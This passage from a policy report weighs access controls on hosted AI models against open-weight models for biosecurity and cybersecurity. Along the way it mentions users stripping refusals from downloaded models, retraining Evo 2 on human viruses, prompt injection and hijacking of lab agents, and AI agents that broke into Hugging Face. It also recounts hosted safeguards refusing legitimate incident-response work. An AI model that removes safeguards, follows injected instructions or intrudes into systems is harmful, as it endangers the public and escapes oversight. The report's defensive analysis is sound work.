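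The fourth step matters because hosted services change often. Fable 5.2 arrived in November with a new underlying model and fewer blocks, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. The provider can't assume that Fable 5.1's injection results apply to that combination, so it has to test the new model and its fallbacks together.

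## Do access controls still help when capable models can be downloaded?

The tests so far measure how often an attacker gets past a control, but someone who can download a comparable model doesn't have to get past any. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have none of a hosted service's checks, and their users can remove any refusals that the developer trained in. If such a model is nearly as good as the hosted one, the postdoc still has to fill in forms and has her virology questions rerouted to a weaker model, while an attacker can avoid these controls by using the open-weight model.

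The controls may also lead honest researchers to switch to downloaded models. A downloaded model that is worse than Fable could still match the Opus model that answers the postdoc's flagged requests, and she could use it without giving anyone her name. If she switches, the provider can no longer notice when someone in her group starts making different kinds of requests.

### How large is the gap?

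Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its combined index of benchmarks was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other testers get different estimates of the gap. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against the leading US models and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then rated that Chinese model, released in June, as similar to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give separate estimates for cybersecurity.

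| Estimate | Abilities compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. That would explain most of the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and the eight months estimated by CAISI, whose tests include private ones. The newsletter Interconnects AI objects that both organisations run the models in simple standard setups rather than the harnesses developers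 train them to use. The gap may therefore be longer than four months, but even eight months is short compared with most vaccine projects.

### What is known about biology?

None of these figures measures biology separately, and UK AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity result to other fields. In CAISI's evaluation, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a test of building working software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The open model has caught up at answering exam questions but not at this long practical task. If biology follows the same pattern, a downloaded model would explain a method about as well as a hosted one but be worse at running a whole project.

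Open models also refuse less often. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, although it didn't check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates on dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 models, with open-weight models well below the highest rates.

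The objection is even stronger for specialised biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The leading tool is often free to download, so there is no gap between it and the best downloadable one.

Evo 2 is an open model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but another team later trained it further on 110 such viruses. The resulting model had a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity. Leaving out data therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from gaining an ability if others can retrain it. But recognising a variant is much easier than designing a virus, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which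 AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

Some newer tools may stay behind a provider's controls. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs without releasing the weights. NTI adds that limiting access may make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

### What can defenders do with a few months?

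A common reply to the objection is that even a short delay is useful. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Each new closed model also starts another delay, so an attacker who relies on downloads stays several months behind.

There is good evidence of a delay, at least in cybersecurity, but less evidence that defenders use it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Users were therefore exposed even though the browser's developers had already fixed the flaws.

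In at least one encouraging case in biology, Microsoft's researchers helped improve DNA-screening software before they published their study of redesigned toxins. But most biological defences take longer to improve than software. Four months is rarely enough to develop a vaccine or pass a law on DNA orders. The claim that biological defences improve enough during the delay is still mostly an assumption.

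### Does the hosted service offer more than the model?

A downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. That rules out a person with a home computer, but not a state or a group with money to rent machines. Smaller models also keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware take a year or less to match the performance of the best available models.

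The hosted service isn't cheaper to run either. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

A hosted agent's tools and support probably help beginners more than experts. In the survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 82.5% of the 57 advanced biological tools had at least one open-source component, so an expert could assemble much of a similar agent. Any estimate of how much worse that agent would be is a guess, because published comparisons mostly test models, not complete scientific services. Lack of laboratory skill is a barrier for users of hosted and downloaded models alike, so it isn't a reason to control only one of them.

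Restricted models may also lead by more in the most dangerous areas, and there is some evidence of this in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found a longer gap between restricted and open models in cybersecurity than in general capabilities, and Mythos Preview scored far above GLM-5.2 on CAISI's exploit test. After UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)), The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* concluded that Chinese open models were getting stronger but remained well behind.

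For biology, the main evidence that access controls still help is Anthropic's own pre-launch judgement that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Independent testers could check this by giving the same biology tasks to Mythos and to the best open model with its refusals removed.

### A model of who is delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these arguments mathematically. It compares four policies for a dual-use AI model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The model includes three groups that respond to the developer's choice. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute if the weights are withheld, while opportunists mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders use their access to improve protection,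 but they may also struggle to find a substitute.

In the simplest version, with the terms rearranged, controlled access beats publishing the weights when

*H* × *ρ* / (*ρ* + *λ*) + *M* + *ρI* > *D* + *B*

The left side is what withholding prevents:

- *H* is the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model.
- *λ* is the rate at which they find a substitute, so 1/*λ* is the average wait in years.
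- *ρ* is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. Commey uses 0.35.
- *M* is the yearly misuse by opportunists that withholding prevents.
- *I* is the one-time loss from releasing weights that nobody can recall.

On the right, *D* is the yearly protection that defenders lose without the model, and *B* covers other lost benefits, such as privacy and competition. *D* is smaller when defenders quickly find a substitute.

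The fraction *ρ* / (*ρ* + *λ*) is the share of *H* that withholding still prevents. It falls quickly as substitutes become easier to find:

| Average wait for a substitute | Share of sophisticated adversaries' harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% |
| 3 years | 51% |
| 8 months | 19% |
| 4 months | 10% |

If withholding delayed a group by the four months Epoch AI reports, it would prevent only about a tenth of this harm. But Commey warns against equating a gap between release dates with the time a particular group needs to get a model working. The estimate also depends on the discount rate, and at 5% a year a four-month delay would prevent less than 2% of the harm.

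The argument that withholding backfires depends on sophisticated adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's example, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so under restriction adversaries have the ability for longer than defenders. That could be true of a state agency and a small hospital, but Commey chose the numbers for illustration and lists both waiting times as unmeasured. If defenders find substitutes faster, they have the ability for longer instead.

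If an adversary already has a substitute, the first term disappears, but withholding is still better if *M* + *ρI* is larger than *D* + *B*. The objection at the start of this section shows that controls may do little against a determined attacker, but it would also need to show that opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses are small.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions in a more complex version. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, and controlled access in 18.3%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges tested. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The severity of opportunistic misuse also mattered: controlled access was best in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the severity range, but only 2.5% in the lowest. An agent that could help someone start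 an epidemic probably belongs near the severe end, where the case for controlled access is stronger than in the overall results.

The comparison is between controlling access to an AI model and publishing its weights. It doesn't separately cover the option of keeping the weights private but relaxing vetting.

The waiting time also depends on the controls. Commey counts theft, distillation and access bought through intermediaries among the ways to get a substitute, and good security slows all three. If open releases alone would give an adversary a substitute after six months on average, and these other routes shorten that to four, closing them would restore the two months. Weak controls on hosted models may therefore be partly why open models are so close behind.

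### When safeguards blocked the defenders

Safeguards can also block people who are responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the records to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and harmful code. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

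The team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from reaching another company.

OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun this work with open-source models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face hasn't named the models that refused, though Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes their provider as one of the leading US companies. Nobody has published a comparison of how often such refusals happen or how long a provider would take to lift one.

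The loose safeguards that helped the responders would also help an attacker. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cybersecurity questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. One successful investigation by a company with many AI engineers doesn't settle the dispute.

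Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to vet a capable self-hosted model and have it ready before an incident.

### A reserve model for the example laboratory

Suppose someone hijacks the vaccine group's agent and alters some of its protein designs. The records would contain both attack commands and viral sequences, so a hosted model's cybersecurity and biology classifiers might each block the investigation. A reserve model could read the records, list the affected files and help the group decide which experiments to repeat. It could also handle basic work if the provider suspended access, as happened under the export controls in June.

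The university should probably run one reserve model for all its laboratories, since a small group is unlikely to have the staff. It needn't be the largest model. The bigger version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but it dates from August 2025 and may struggle with a complicated attack. The university can test this by giving the model the records of an old incident whose cause is known.

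Vetting the model should include tests for prompt injection, because an attacker's files are an obvious place to hide instructions. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, but CAISI's automated attacker had more success, and GLM-5.2 resisted it less well than the closed US models did. The reserve model should therefore work on a read-only copy of the records, without an internet connection.

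A downloaded model also needs its own access controls, because no provider monitors its use. A dishonest member of the vaccine group would want an unmonitored model with weak refusals. The university could require two people to start the model, one of them from outside the group, and keep a log that neither can edit. It should also check the model's fingerprint before each use.

Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for identified responders working on one case. They would work in an isolated workspace, and someone would review the log afterwards. The university wouldn't need the hardware, but the group would have to send its sequences to the provider, and the mode would be useless if the provider had suspended the account. The provider would also have to stop a thief with the postdoc's credentials from declaring an emergency.
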